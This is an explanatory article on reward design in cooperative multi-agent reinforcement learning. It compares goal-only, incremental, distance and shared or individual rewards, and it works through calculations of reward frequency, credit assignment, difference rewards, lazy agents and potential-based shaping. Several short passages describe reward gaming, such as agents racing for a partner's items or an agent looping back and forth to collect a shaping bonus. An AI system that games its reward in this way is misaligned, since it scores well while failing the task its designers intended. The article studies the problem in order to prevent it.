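# Goal-only and incremental rewards in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

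## Goal-only and incremental rewards in a team of learning agents

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do a job together. The agents aren't told which actions are right. Instead they receive a number, the reward, after they act, and over many attempts each agent shifts towards the behaviour that has brought more of it. The designer therefore has to express the job as a reward. If a team has to gather ten items, a goal-only reward gives 1 when the tenth item is in and nothing before that, while an incremental reward gives 1 for every new item. The job is the same in both cases, but the choice of reward affects how soon the agents have anything to learn from, which of their actions the learning strengthens, and whether they end up doing the job or something else that brings reward.

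### The setting and its symbols

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a list of nine components, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩. Two robots collecting boxes in a warehouse are enough to give each of them a meaning:

- I is the set of agents, here the two robots.
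- S is the set of states. A state is the full truth about the warehouse at one moment: where both robots stand and which boxes remain.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, such as a step in one of four directions or an attempt to lift a box. One action from each agent makes up the joint action **a**.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that the joint action **a**, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
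- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, for instance the contents of the squares around it, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the run ends.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

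One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. At every step all the agents choose their actions simultaneously, each from what it has seen itself; the state changes, each agent receives a new observation and the team receives its reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with the discount applied:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

When γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 fifty steps ahead adds about 0.61 to the current return. Setting γ to 1 removes this discounting and is workable when the horizon is finite.

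A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Each robot sees only its corner of the warehouse, so it usually does better to act on its local history, meaning its own past observations and actions, than on its latest observation alone. The agents' policies together form the joint policy, and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return. A policy's expected return is called its value. Learning methods often use the Q-value, which is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. Without a full model of the warehouse, the agents cannot calculate these values exactly, so they estimate them from the rewards they receive. If all those rewards are zero, the estimates give the agents no basis for choosing one action over another.

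A team of agents cannot try every joint policy. By Amato's counting formula, an agent with five actions and only two possible observations has 15 possible observation histories over four steps, which gives 5¹⁵ deterministic policies, or about 30 billion. Two such agents have about 9 × 10²⁰ joint policies. In practice a team samples a tiny fraction of these, and the reward has to guide it towards the useful ones.

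### Gathering and capture

Most of the experiments that bear on the choice of reward use one of two kinds of task.

In a gathering task, agents move on a grid and collect items. The episode ends when no items remain or time runs out. Some items may be too heavy for one agent, so two or more must stand beside the item and lift in the same step. An agent that arrives alone gets no reward, even if the same choice would have been good with a partner.

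In a capture task, a group of hunters must close in on a moving target, but versions differ in what counts as a capture. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) uses two hunters who must both come within close range of the prey. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), several predators chase a faster prey, and one touch by any of them is enough. The prey follows a simple fixed rule, and a predator sees nothing beyond a set radius. Requiring one touch demands much less teamwork than requiring two hunters in range at once, even if the prey's speed makes cooperation useful in both versions.

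The tasks differ in how easily a reward can track progress. Items don't move, and a collected item stays collected, so progress in gathering is easy to count. In a chase, hunters can lose their progress in a single step, because prey that two of them have nearly cornered can slip out between them.

### What the reward pays for

Nimonkar and colleagues write the goal-only reward as

rₜ = 1 if gₜ = g, and 0 otherwise.

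Here g is the commanded goal, the outcome the designer wants, and gₜ is the achieved goal, the outcome that the agents' combined observations show at step t. A goal need not specify the whole state. The paper's experiments include battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used test in which a team of game units fights an enemy team. In these battles, the achieved goal is the enemies' total remaining health and the commanded goal is zero, so the survivors' positions do not matter. For gathering, the paper suggests the goal "collect 10 trees". Separating the achieved goal from the commanded goal also allows hindsight relabelling, in which the learner treats a state the team reached as if it had been the goal, and so can learn from a failed episode.

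The formula gives a reward for every step the team spends in the goal state, so maximising the return means maximising discounted time there. If the episode instead ends when the team arrives at step t, the return from the start is γᵗ, and successful episodes differ only in how soon the team arrived. The formula needs adjusting in continuous space because a robot will almost never stand on one exact point. For their walking robots, Nimonkar and colleagues therefore give the reward-driven methods a reward whenever the robot is within half a metre of the target.

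A team goal can also combine individual goals. *CCL* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but counts the team as being in its goal state only when every agent is at its own goal. If three agents are at their goals and the fourth is one square away, the team earns zero, just as it would if no agent had ever moved.

An incremental reward gives points for each separate piece of progress, such as collecting a new item or removing an enemy. If a team collects nine of ten items before time runs out, its undiscounted return is 9 at one point per item and 0 under the goal-only reward. Designers can vary the size of the incremental rewards, and some foraging benchmarks scale them to the size of the item.

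With a distance reward, an agent receives a score at every step based on how near it is to its target, even before any agent has achieved anything. A hunter might lose a point for each square between it and the prey. The reward changes with almost every move, so the agent has plenty to learn from, but the designer has to assume that nearer is better, and a wall between hunter and prey can make that assumption false.

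Added rewards can change which joint policy is best. One kind, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged. It assigns a score to each state and rewards the discounted change in that score from one state to the next.

The main argument for a goal-only reward is that it avoids the need to design incremental rewards. Lin and colleagues argue that incremental rewards depend on prior knowledge, which often fails to cover all the interactions between agents. Nimonkar and colleagues add that a team without incremental rewards remains free to find strategies the designer had not thought of, but they concede that some tasks are hard to state as goals. Neither argument shows that a team can learn from a goal-only reward in a reasonable time, which has to be tested by experiment.

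The literature uses the word "sparse" inconsistently. Authors call the goal-only reward sparse, binary or 0/1, and call rewards that arrive at nearly every step dense, but some have also called incremental rewards sparse. When Nimonkar and colleagues compared their method with two others designed for sparse rewards, they gave every method 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. They point out that the papers that introduced those two methods had also used bonuses for individual enemies and penalties for damage to allies. A claim that a method "works with sparse rewards" therefore means little unless the reader checks what was rewarded.

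### Who receives it

Who receives a reward is a separate choice from whether it is goal-only or incremental. A shared reward gives every agent the same amount, whoever did the work, while an individual reward depends only on what the agent receiving it did or took part in. A mixed reward combines the two. Strictly, a Dec-POMDP covers only shared rewards, because it has one reward function R for the whole team. If agents have different rewards, the model is a stochastic game, with a separate reward function Rᵢ for each agent.

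Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate the difference between shared and individual rewards with a gathering task in which two agents receive a positive reward for each item and a small penalty for each step. If the agents share the rewards, the best plan is to divide the items so as to finish quickly. If each agent keeps its own rewards, it can do better by hurrying to the items near its partner first and leaving those near itself for later, even though the whole task then takes longer. The same events are rewarded in both versions, but individual rewards give the agents a reason to race each other.

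Authors do not always say whether rewards are shared or individual. Maisonhaute and colleagues examine a 2017 navigation task by Lowe and colleagues, in which agents must spread out over a set of landmarks. The team earns a shared distance reward and there is a penalty for collisions, but the paper does not specify whether the penalty applies to every agent or only to those that collided. In the released code, it applies to every agent. Some systems mix shared and individual rewards. In a 2022 traffic-signal system by Zhang and colleagues, each junction receives a reward for its own traffic plus a weighted share of its neighbours' rewards.

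The table shows each combination of the two choices, with invented rewards for a gathering task (G) and a capture task (C). A "charge" is a negative reward.

| The reward pays for | Shared by the whole team | Individual | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | G: when the last item is in, 1 to every agent. C: when the last prey is caught, 1 to every hunter. | G: when the last item is in, 1 to each agent that collected any. C: when the last prey is caught, 1 to each hunter that took part in a catch. | G: when the last item is in, ½ to every agent and ½ more to those that collected any. C: when the last prey is caught, ½ to every hunter and ½ more to those that took part in a catch. |
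| **Increment** | G: for each new item, 1 to every agent. C: for each prey caught, 1 to every hunter. | G: for each new item, 1 to the agents that lifted it. C: for each prey caught, 1 to the hunters in range. | G: for each new item, ½ to every agent and ½ more to the lifters. C: for each prey caught, ½ to every hunter and ½ more to those in range. |
| **Distance** | G: at every step, a charge to all for the average distance from agents to their nearest items. C: at every step, a charge to all for the hunters' average distance from the prey. | G: at every step, a charge to each agent for its own distance from the nearest item. C: at every step, a charge to each hunter for its own distance from the prey. | G: at every step, half the agent's own charge plus half the team's average charge. C: the same, with distances from the prey. |

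Some cells can describe the same reward. If there is only one prey and the episode ends when the hunters catch it, a reward per prey caught is the same as a goal-only reward. The two differ only if there are several prey or if the designer also rewards partial progress, such as damage.

Comparisons between cells of the table can easily confound two changes. For example, an experiment that compares a shared goal-only reward with individual rewards per item changes both whether the reward is shared and what earns it, so a difference in results has two possible causes. Common software makes this mistake easier to make. Maisonhaute and colleagues found that the widely used libraries they examined compute the reward inside the environment, so researchers who want to change only the reward usually have to modify or wrap the environment for each experiment.

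### Credit between steps and between agents

Credit over time is the problem of finding which earlier actions led to a reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues use the example of chess, where the only reward comes at the end and the last move is certainly not the sole cause of the win. With a goal-only reward, any action since the start could have contributed. An incremental reward shortens the gap between actions and reward, since the actions that led to the fourth item lie mostly between the third item and the fourth.

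Credit assignment between agents is the problem of finding whose actions led to a shared reward. Suppose one collector sees an item and walks away from it, and in the same step its partner picks up another item. Both receive 1, which may strengthen the first collector's habit of walking away. Rewarding the team for each item doesn't prevent this, and the more often partners collect items, the more often it can happen. Individual rewards link actions to rewards more clearly, but they lead to the racing described above. Another remedy is the difference reward, which gives an agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent's contribution.

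Even with clear credit, a team can get stuck in a poor equilibrium, where no single agent gains by changing only its own policy. For example, two robots might share a reward for each box they clear from a warehouse that has several light boxes and one heavy box that needs both robots. If both ignore the heavy box, a robot that goes to it alone only wastes time, so neither has a reason to change, although both would gain by going together. A goal-only reward for clearing the warehouse can leave them just as stuck, because they earn nothing whether both ignore the heavy box or one goes to it alone.

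How much the agents know during training also matters. In independent learning, each agent learns from its own observations and treats the others as part of the environment, which keeps changing because the others are learning too. IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation) is the usual example. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes centralised training as letting agents use the full state and one another's policies and experiences while they learn, after which each acts on its own history. Examples include MAPPO, which trains a value estimate on team-wide information, and QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. The distinction is not sharp, since Nimonkar and colleagues run IPPO with one set of network weights for all agents, and Amato counts such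 sharing as a form of centralised training.

Reward gaming is behaviour that scores well on the reward as written but not on the task its designer intended. The collector that hurries to its partner's items is a mild example, if the designer wanted the grid cleared quickly.

### What the evidence has to answer

The choice between goal-only and incremental rewards depends on signal, credit and unintended behaviour. Signal is how often a team that has not yet learned anything receives a reward. Credit is whether a reward reinforces the actions, and the agents, that brought it about. Unintended behaviour occurs when a team maximises the reward without doing the job.

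The answers need different kinds of evidence. For a small task, one can calculate from the rules how often random movement earns a reward. Success rates depend on signal, credit and the learning algorithm, so they can be used to compare rewards only if the experimenter keeps the algorithm fixed. Detecting reward gaming requires a separate measure of the task, such as the time needed to clear the grid or the share of episodes that end in a capture, because a team that games its reward also has a high return.

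## Calculations of how often each reward arrives and which agent it credits

Suppose an untrained team has to gather five items, and its agents, moving at random, find each item in 30% of episodes, independently of the other items. The team finds all five with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, so a goal-only reward arrives about once in 412 episodes. An incremental reward of 1 per item averages 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 per episode, and the team receives at least one reward in 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, of episodes.

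Learning programs usually update a policy from a batch of episodes. A batch of 100 episodes has a 78% chance of containing no goal-only reward. On average, a batch of this size contains about 17 episodes in which the team found no items, 36 with one, 31 with two, 13 with three and 3 with four. The goal-only reward is zero for all these episodes, whereas the incremental reward distinguishes them by the number of items found.

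The difference in how often the two rewards arrive grows with the number of items. With ten items, the goal-only reward arrives about once in 169,000 episodes, while the incremental reward arrives at least once in 97% of episodes. The difference shrinks as the team improves. A team that finds each of five items with probability 0.9 finds them all in 59% of episodes, which is often enough to learn from. The goal-only reward is therefore scarcest at the start of training, when the team has nothing else to learn from.

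### Why a batch of zeros teaches nothing

Policy-gradient methods, which include IPPO and MAPPO, make an action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. In the simplest version, each episode contributes

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · Gₜ

to an agent's update. Here hₜ is the agent's local history, aₜ is the action it took, and ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the change to the policy's parameters that would make that action more likely. The return Gₜ sets the size and sign of the change. If every return in the batch is zero, every product is zero and the policy stays exactly as it was, however varied the team's behaviour.

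Most implementations subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, so that each action is weighted by how much the return after it exceeds that estimate. This doesn't help the goal-only learner, because a baseline fitted to zeros is also zero. With the incremental reward, an undiscounted baseline settles near 1.5. An episode with three items then strengthens the actions taken in it and an empty episode weakens them, so the team also learns from poor episodes.

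Some algorithms add a term that favours unpredictable actions. Iqbal and Sha (2019) use one, soft actor-critic, in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Without rewards, its update may not be zero, but it only pushes the agents towards the random behaviour they started with. Iqbal and Sha point out that if random actions never earn a reward, an agent never gets a signal to start learning from.

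Replacing the zeros with penalties does not always give agents more to learn from. *A Cooperation Graph Approach for Multiagent Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) trains 15 agents to protect six landmarks from five invaders. The team receives +1 if every landmark survives to the time limit and −1 otherwise. If every episode in a batch has the same negative return, the baseline equals that return and the agents learn nothing from the batch. But if failure ends the episode early and γ is 0.99, a penalty at step 50 is worth −0.61 at the start of the episode and a penalty at step 60 is worth −0.55, so the agents can learn to delay the invaders even if they have never stopped them.

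### Several agents in one place

Capture also requires agents to succeed together. Suppose each hunter is beside the target with probability 0.1 at a given step, independently of the others. Two given hunters are both there with probability 0.01, and four with probability 0.0001. In a 100-step episode, two given hunters are therefore beside the target together for an average of 1 step, and four for an average of 0.01 steps. A capture that needs all four can happen in at most 1% of episodes, whether or not the steps are independent.

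Rewarding each prey caught helps less here than rewarding each item did in the gathering example. With three prey, each reward still requires four hunters around one of them, so rewards arrive at most about three times as often as with a single prey. A reward given whenever any of the four hunters is beside the prey would arrive in 34% of steps, often enough for random movement to find it, but it would also reward hunters that never complete a capture.

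The interception task has the same difficulty. One agent cannot slow an invader, two can balance its force, and three can push it back. If each of the 15 agents picked one of the five invaders at random and always reached it, each invader would get exactly three agents in 0.55% of episodes, or about one in 181. Fu and colleagues build the skill of reaching an invader into their method, so the learner only has to decide which group of agents goes where. Even so, the team received little except the failure penalty for roughly the first 100,000 episodes, and it needed between 200,000 and 400,000 episodes to reach the top reward.

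The paper distinguishes two difficulties in such tasks. First-order sparsity is the difficulty a single agent has in working out which of its earlier actions led to a rare reward. Second-order sparsity is the difficulty a team has when learning must divide a reward among the agents before it can divide each agent's share among that agent's earlier actions. The paper gives no formula for measuring either. Fu and colleagues avoid dividing rewards among agents by training a single network to direct the whole team, which leaves one learner with one stream of decisions, but the designer has to supply the group actions.

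An incremental reward mainly reduces first-order sparsity, because a shared payment still leaves open who earned it.

The paper's second task shows how much information a goal-only reward can discard. A team of 50 robots has to deliver four heavy cargoes. It earns 0.1 for each cargo that starts to move, another 0.1 for each that arrives, and 1 more if all four arrive in time, for a maximum of 1.8. When the method could divide the robots into only three groups, the team averaged 0.64 and its success rate was zero. The most it could have earned without finishing was 0.7, so on average it came close to moving all four cargoes and delivering three. A goal-only reward would have given it nothing for this progress. With ten groups, the team succeeded in 99.8% of episodes.

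### What discounting does to a late reward

Even when a team reaches the goal, discounting can make the reward's value at the start of the episode tiny. With γ = 0.99, the value that Fu and colleagues use, a reward of 1 after 100 steps counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and after 500 steps it counts as about 0.007. Suppose a team collects its five items at steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. With an incremental reward of 1 per item, the return is about 2.85, of which the first item contributes 0.82. With a goal-only reward of 1 when the last item is collected, the return is about 0.37.

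Small returns are a problem because learners estimate values from samples, and discounting also shrinks the differences between actions. If every estimate were exact, the best action would still have the highest value. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measure these differences with the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. Their example is a corridor of 60 states with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. A wasted step at the start delays the goal from step 59 to step 60, which lowers the return from about 0.0485 to 0.0461. The gap is 0.0024, which a modest estimation error can hide. If the agent instead receives a reward of −1 for every step, the gap is 0.0485, about 20 times larger.

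A higher discount factor preserves more of a late reward's value. With γ = 0.999, a reward that arrives after 500 steps still has 61% of its original value. However, Sowerby and colleagues note that common learning algorithms converge faster when the discount factor is smaller, so preserving a distant reward this way slows learning.

### Paying for the goal or charging for each step

A step cost is neither a goal-only nor an incremental reward, since the agent pays it whether or not it makes progress. It nevertheless allows a sharper calculation of how a reward affects the search for the goal. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, carried out that calculation for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one value for each action in each state. After every action in their deterministic setting, the learner replaces the old value:

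Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the new state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The agent always takes the action with the highest value in its current state.

Suppose every value in the table starts at zero and only reaching the goal gives a reward. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every update leaves the values at zero. The table therefore doesn't record what the agent has tried, and an agent that breaks ties at random moves at random. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) shows that the average number of actions before the first success can then grow exponentially with the number of states.

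In a hypothetical corridor of 20 places, one action at each place moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that moves randomly has to choose "forward" 20 times in a row to get through, which takes about 2.1 million actions on average.

With a reward of −1 per step, the value of the first action the agent tries drops from 0 to −1. When the agent returns to that state, the untried action still has value 0, so the agent takes it. The lowered values record where the agent has been, but not where the goal is. Koenig and Simmons prove that, with this reward, the number of actions before the first success grows at most with the cube of the number of states, n³. For the 21 states of the corridor, n³ is only 9,261, although the bound leaves out a constant factor.

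No learner that starts without knowledge of the task can improve on the cubic growth in the worst case. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) construct a task in which any such learner can need about n³/6 actions, even if it builds a map and plans with it. In some other tasks, a map reduces the growth from n³ to n².

Koenig also shows that the goal-only reward becomes manageable if every value in the table starts at 1. An action that doesn't reach the goal then falls from 1 to γ, so the untried actions again look better. He proves that this learner is equivalent to one with step costs by converting each value q in its table into −1 − log_γ q, the value that the learner with step costs would hold. If both learners break ties the same way, they take the same actions all the way to the goal. The important thing for a table learner is that trying an action makes it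 look worse, which either the reward or the starting values can achieve.

The proofs cover one agent in a finite world that does not change. The agent sees the full state, each action always has the same result, and every state can be reached from every other. The bound limits how many actions the agent takes before it first reaches the goal, not before it learns the best route. Koenig explains that chance alone can make the argument fail, because a run of bad luck can make a good action look so poor that an agent that always picks the highest-valued action never tries it again.

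A team violates more of these conditions. If one controller directs two robots that can each occupy any of 60 squares, there are 3,600 joint states, and the cube of that is about 47 billion. Independent learners have smaller tables, but each learner's environment changes as its partner learns. The theorem is therefore a reason to try step costs or optimistic starting values in a team, but it doesn't guarantee that either will work.

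On the corridor of 60 states, Sowerby and colleagues found that Q-learning learned faster from a penalty on each step than from a reward for reaching the goal. They counted how often the learner preferred the correct action, since total reward is not comparable between reward functions. But the experiment doesn't test the exponential claim, because a wrong move in this corridor sets the agent back only a step or two, and an agent moving at random reaches the far end after about 3,500 steps on average.

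They also tested incremental rewards by placing a subgoal at every third state and reducing the penalty there from 1 to 0.7, while keeping a reward of 1 at the goal. The agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. When the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal, it learned much faster. The agent receives these rewards every time it visits a subgoal, unlike a reward for a new item, so the experiment doesn't carry over directly to gathering. But it shows that frequent rewards can slow learning if they differ little between good and bad moves.

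### Whose reward it was

Suppose three agents collect five items. A collects three, B collects two and C stands still. Under a shared incremental reward, each agent receives 5, so C's own reward does not show that it was idle.

Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of a collector that walks away from an item just as its partner picks one up. This is a milder case because such mistakes in credit tend to cancel over many episodes. If the partner collects just as often whatever the first agent does, approaching the item brings the partner's rewards plus one more. The shared reward is therefore right on average, but each sample is very noisy. If the amounts the agents collect vary equally and independently, each agent accounts for 1/N of the variation in a team of N. In a team of ten, the other nine agents account for 90% of the variation, so an agent needs roughly ten times as many episodes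 to measure the effect of its own actions as it would alone.

The difference reward removes much of this noise:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

G is the team's score, z is the record of what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ is the same record without agent i's contribution. In the example, removing A's items leaves the team with two items, so A's difference reward is 5 − 2 = 3. B receives 2 and C receives 0.

The idea comes from work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA in the late 1990s. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) call an early version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it resembles how much the score would change if the agent had never existed. To calculate it, they set everything the agent affects to zero and compute the score again. This requires no model of how the world behaves, because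 they do not rerun the world to find out what the other agents would have done.

The second term of the difference reward doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. The shared reward also has this property, but the two rewards differ in what Wolpert and colleagues call learnability, which is how strongly a reward responds to the agent's own changes compared with everyone else's.

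In one experiment, 168 simulated agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night scored best with six visitors and poorly when it was empty or crowded. Each agent kept a running estimate of its reward for each night and tended to choose the nights with the highest estimates. When all nights counted equally, agents with the shared reward took 6,500 weeks to settle on a good pattern, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. A third group received an equal share of their own night's score. That reward depended on the agent's own choice, but the total score got worse over time because an agent could still gain by crowding onto a good night.

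This is good evidence about assigning credit between agents, because all three groups used the same learning rule with the same settings. But each choice had its effect in the same week, so the test involved almost no assigning of credit over time. Every choice also received a graded score, and the agents never had to search for a rare success.

The difference reward can also require less information than a shared reward. In the bar problem, an agent needs only the attendance on its own night. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that with a shared reward in a large data network, every router would need the throughput of the whole network at every step.

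A related version subtracts the team's average score over the actions the agent might have taken, in place of its score without the agent. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls this the "aristocrat utility". Iqbal and Sha use the same comparison inside a learning algorithm. Leaving out their exploration bonus, it is

Aᵢ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′) · Q(s, a′, **a**₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′, weighted by the probability that the agent takes each one, while the other agents' actions **a**₋ᵢ stay fixed. If a partner's item arrives whatever agent i does, its reward appears in both terms and cancels. But the algorithm has to learn Q from the rewards, and if they have all been zero, they give it no way to compare actions.

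A goal-only reward makes the difference reward much less useful. The table assumes that the agents don't get in one another's way and that no other agent would have collected the missing agent's items.

| What happened | Shared reward to each agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per item; A collects three, B two, C none | 5 | A 3, B 2, C 0 |
| 1 for all five items; the same hauls | 1 | A 1, B 1, C 0 |
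| 1 for a capture that needs four hunters; four arrive | 1 | 1 to each |
| The same capture; five arrive | 1 | 0 to each |
| The same capture; only three arrive | 0 | 0 to each |

With exactly four hunters beside the target, removing any one turns success into failure, so each receives a difference reward of 1. With five, any four would have succeeded without the fifth, so all five receive 0 even though the capture succeeded. If each of five hunters is beside the target with probability 0.1, exactly four are there in 0.045% of steps. The difference reward can therefore be rarer than the goal-only reward it is calculated from. It improves credit assignment between agents but adds no signal where the team's score provides none.

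### Lazy agents

Sunehag and colleagues, who introduced value-decomposition networks in 2017, described a failure in which one agent learns the task while its partner, the "lazy agent", learns to do almost nothing. This happens because the partner's early, clumsy attempts get in the way of the agent that has already learned.

In a hypothetical example, agent A collects four items per episode when agent B stands still. When B moves at random, it collects 0.3 items on average but blocks A often enough that A collects only three. The team's score falls from 4 to 3.3, so a shared reward trains B to stand still. If B had time to become as good as A, the team might collect eight.

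The shared reward gives B correct information, since moving about does lower the team's score for now. For the same reason, a difference reward that compares the score with a rerun without B doesn't help, because it gives B 3.3 − 4 = −0.7 for moving and 0 for standing still. Estimating the score without B by subtracting only B's own items would give B +0.3 for moving, as an individual reward would, but this leaves out the item A lost because of B, so the reward no longer follows the team's score. The designer has to choose between encouraging B to practise and penalising it for the harm it does while practising.

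A goal-only reward can produce the same result. If A can finish the job alone, an undiscounted reward of 1 at the end gives B no reason to help. Discounting gives B a reason if its help saves time. With γ = 0.99, finishing in 50 steps instead of 100 raises the return from 0.37 to 0.61. But B gets no benefit until it is competent enough to save those steps.

The remedy in the 2017 paper was to write the team's value as a sum of separate values, one for each agent:

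Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N

The program adjusts the sum of the agents' terms to fit the team's return, and each agent chooses its actions by its own term. If an agent's actions make no difference to the return, its term tends to end up nearly the same for all of them, while useful actions raise the term of the agent that takes them. QMIX later replaced the plain sum with a more flexible combination in which the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Both methods change how the program divides the reward but not the reward itself, so neither makes a rare success more frequent. A plain sum also cannot exactly represent the value of lifting a heavy item, because lifting is valuable only when two agents do it together.

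### What these calculations leave out

The probability of 0.3 for each item assumes that agents move at random and never change their behavior. But a team can change how it explores before it earns its first reward. Iqbal and Sha give agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, and one version of the bonus depends on how new a place is to the teammate that knows it best. In a search for missing people, this discourages agents from covering the same ground. In other tasks agents do better exploring together, so the method learns which kind of bonus to follow. The chance of finding an item can therefore rise while the task reward is still zero. Contrastive learning also gets a training signal from episodes without any success. The calculations also ignore limits on how much information agents can exchange, which matter for teams of language models.

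The results for Q-learning assume a table with a separate entry for each state. A neural network generalises across states, so a single success can improve an agent's behaviour in places it has never visited. For example, an agent that learns to approach an item in one corner may also approach a similar item in another. Generalisation can also weaken exploration when the values start high to encourage it, because a lower return than expected in one state can reduce the values of similar states before the agent has tried them.

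The independence assumption is the most likely source of error in these numbers. Suppose the items start close by in half the episodes, where the team finds each with probability 0.5, and far away in the other half, where the probability is 0.1. The average is still 0.3 per item and 1.5 items per episode, but the team now finds all five in about one episode in 64 instead of one in 412, and the chance of finding at least one falls from 83% to 69%. Similarly, if all four hunters travel as a group and the group is beside the target in 10% of steps, they are there together with probability 0.1, not the 0.0001 that independence would give. If they block one another's path, the probability may be close to zero.

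## Proofs about when an incremental reward changes the task

An incremental reward gives an untrained team more to learn from, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose a team must collect five items and can follow one of two joint policies. The safe policy always collects exactly four items. The risky policy collects all five in half its episodes and only two in the other half. With an incremental reward of 1 per item, the safe policy earns 4 and the risky policy averages 3.5. With a goal-only reward of 1, the safe policy earns 0 and the risky policy averages 0.5. A team that learns perfectly from the incremental reward will therefore choose the safe policy, which never collects all five items.

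Without discounting, the incremental reward ranks policies by the average number of items they collect, and the goal-only reward ranks them by how often they collect all five. If some policy collects all five every time, it comes first in both rankings. The rankings can disagree about the best policy only if every policy sometimes fails to collect all five, for instance because time is short or the world is partly random.

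Even when success is certain, discounting can make the two rewards rank policies differently. Suppose γ = 0.99 and one policy collects its items at steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, while another collects them at steps 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The first earns more from the incremental reward, 4.57 against 4.10, because it collects four items by step 4. The second finishes sooner, so it earns more from the goal-only reward, 0.74 against 0.67.

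One fix is to keep the item rewards and add a bonus B for finishing. The safe policy still earns 4, and the risky policy now averages 3.5 + 0.5B, so the risky policy is better if B is greater than 1. But the bonus needed in other tasks depends on how many items a policy gives up to raise the chance of finishing, which a designer rarely knows before training. If a policy gives up one item on average to raise that chance by one percentage point, the bonus has to exceed 100.

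### Extra rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original one. Here γ has to be the discount factor that the learner uses.

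Suppose the potential is the number of items the team holds. If γ is 1, the team gains 1 when it picks up an item and loses 1 when it drops one. If γ is 0.99, the team gains 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96 when it goes from three items to four, and loses 0.04 on every later step that it still holds four.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of added rewards to the lack of this form. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on their paper, illustrates one such failure with a short corridor. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step to the right to speed the agent up. A step right then gives 2 and a step left gives −1, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 on every round trip and can do so forever. If the designer instead gives the places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right,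 a step right still gives 2 but a step left gives −4. Each round trip then loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

The same form can turn a distance reward into a safe one. In a chase, the designer can set the potential to minus the hunters' distance from the prey. Hunters then gain reward when they close in and lose as much when the prey gets away (if γ is 1), so they can't accumulate reward by repeatedly letting it go and catching up again.

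To see why the extra rewards cancel, take an episode of three steps and discount each extra reward according to when it arrives:

F(s₀, s₁) = γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γF(s₁, s₂) = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ²F(s₂, s₃) = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

When we add the three lines, γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for an episode of N steps with an original return of U:

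shaped return = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agents cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀ before they act, but they can influence the final state, s_N. If Φ(s_N) is always zero, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

Klassen also gives a second proof, using Q-values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal Q-values in the original task gives the equation for the shaped task. The shaped Q-value of an action is therefore its original Q-value minus Φ(s). This lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The identity holds for every policy, so a policy that is slightly worse than optimal in one task is worse by the same amount in the other.

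### The potential at the end of an episode

In Klassen's corridor, the goal keeps a potential of 9. This doesn't change the task because there is no discounting and every finished episode ends at the goal and gains the same 9. Keeping a potential at the end of an episode can change the task when episodes can end in different states.

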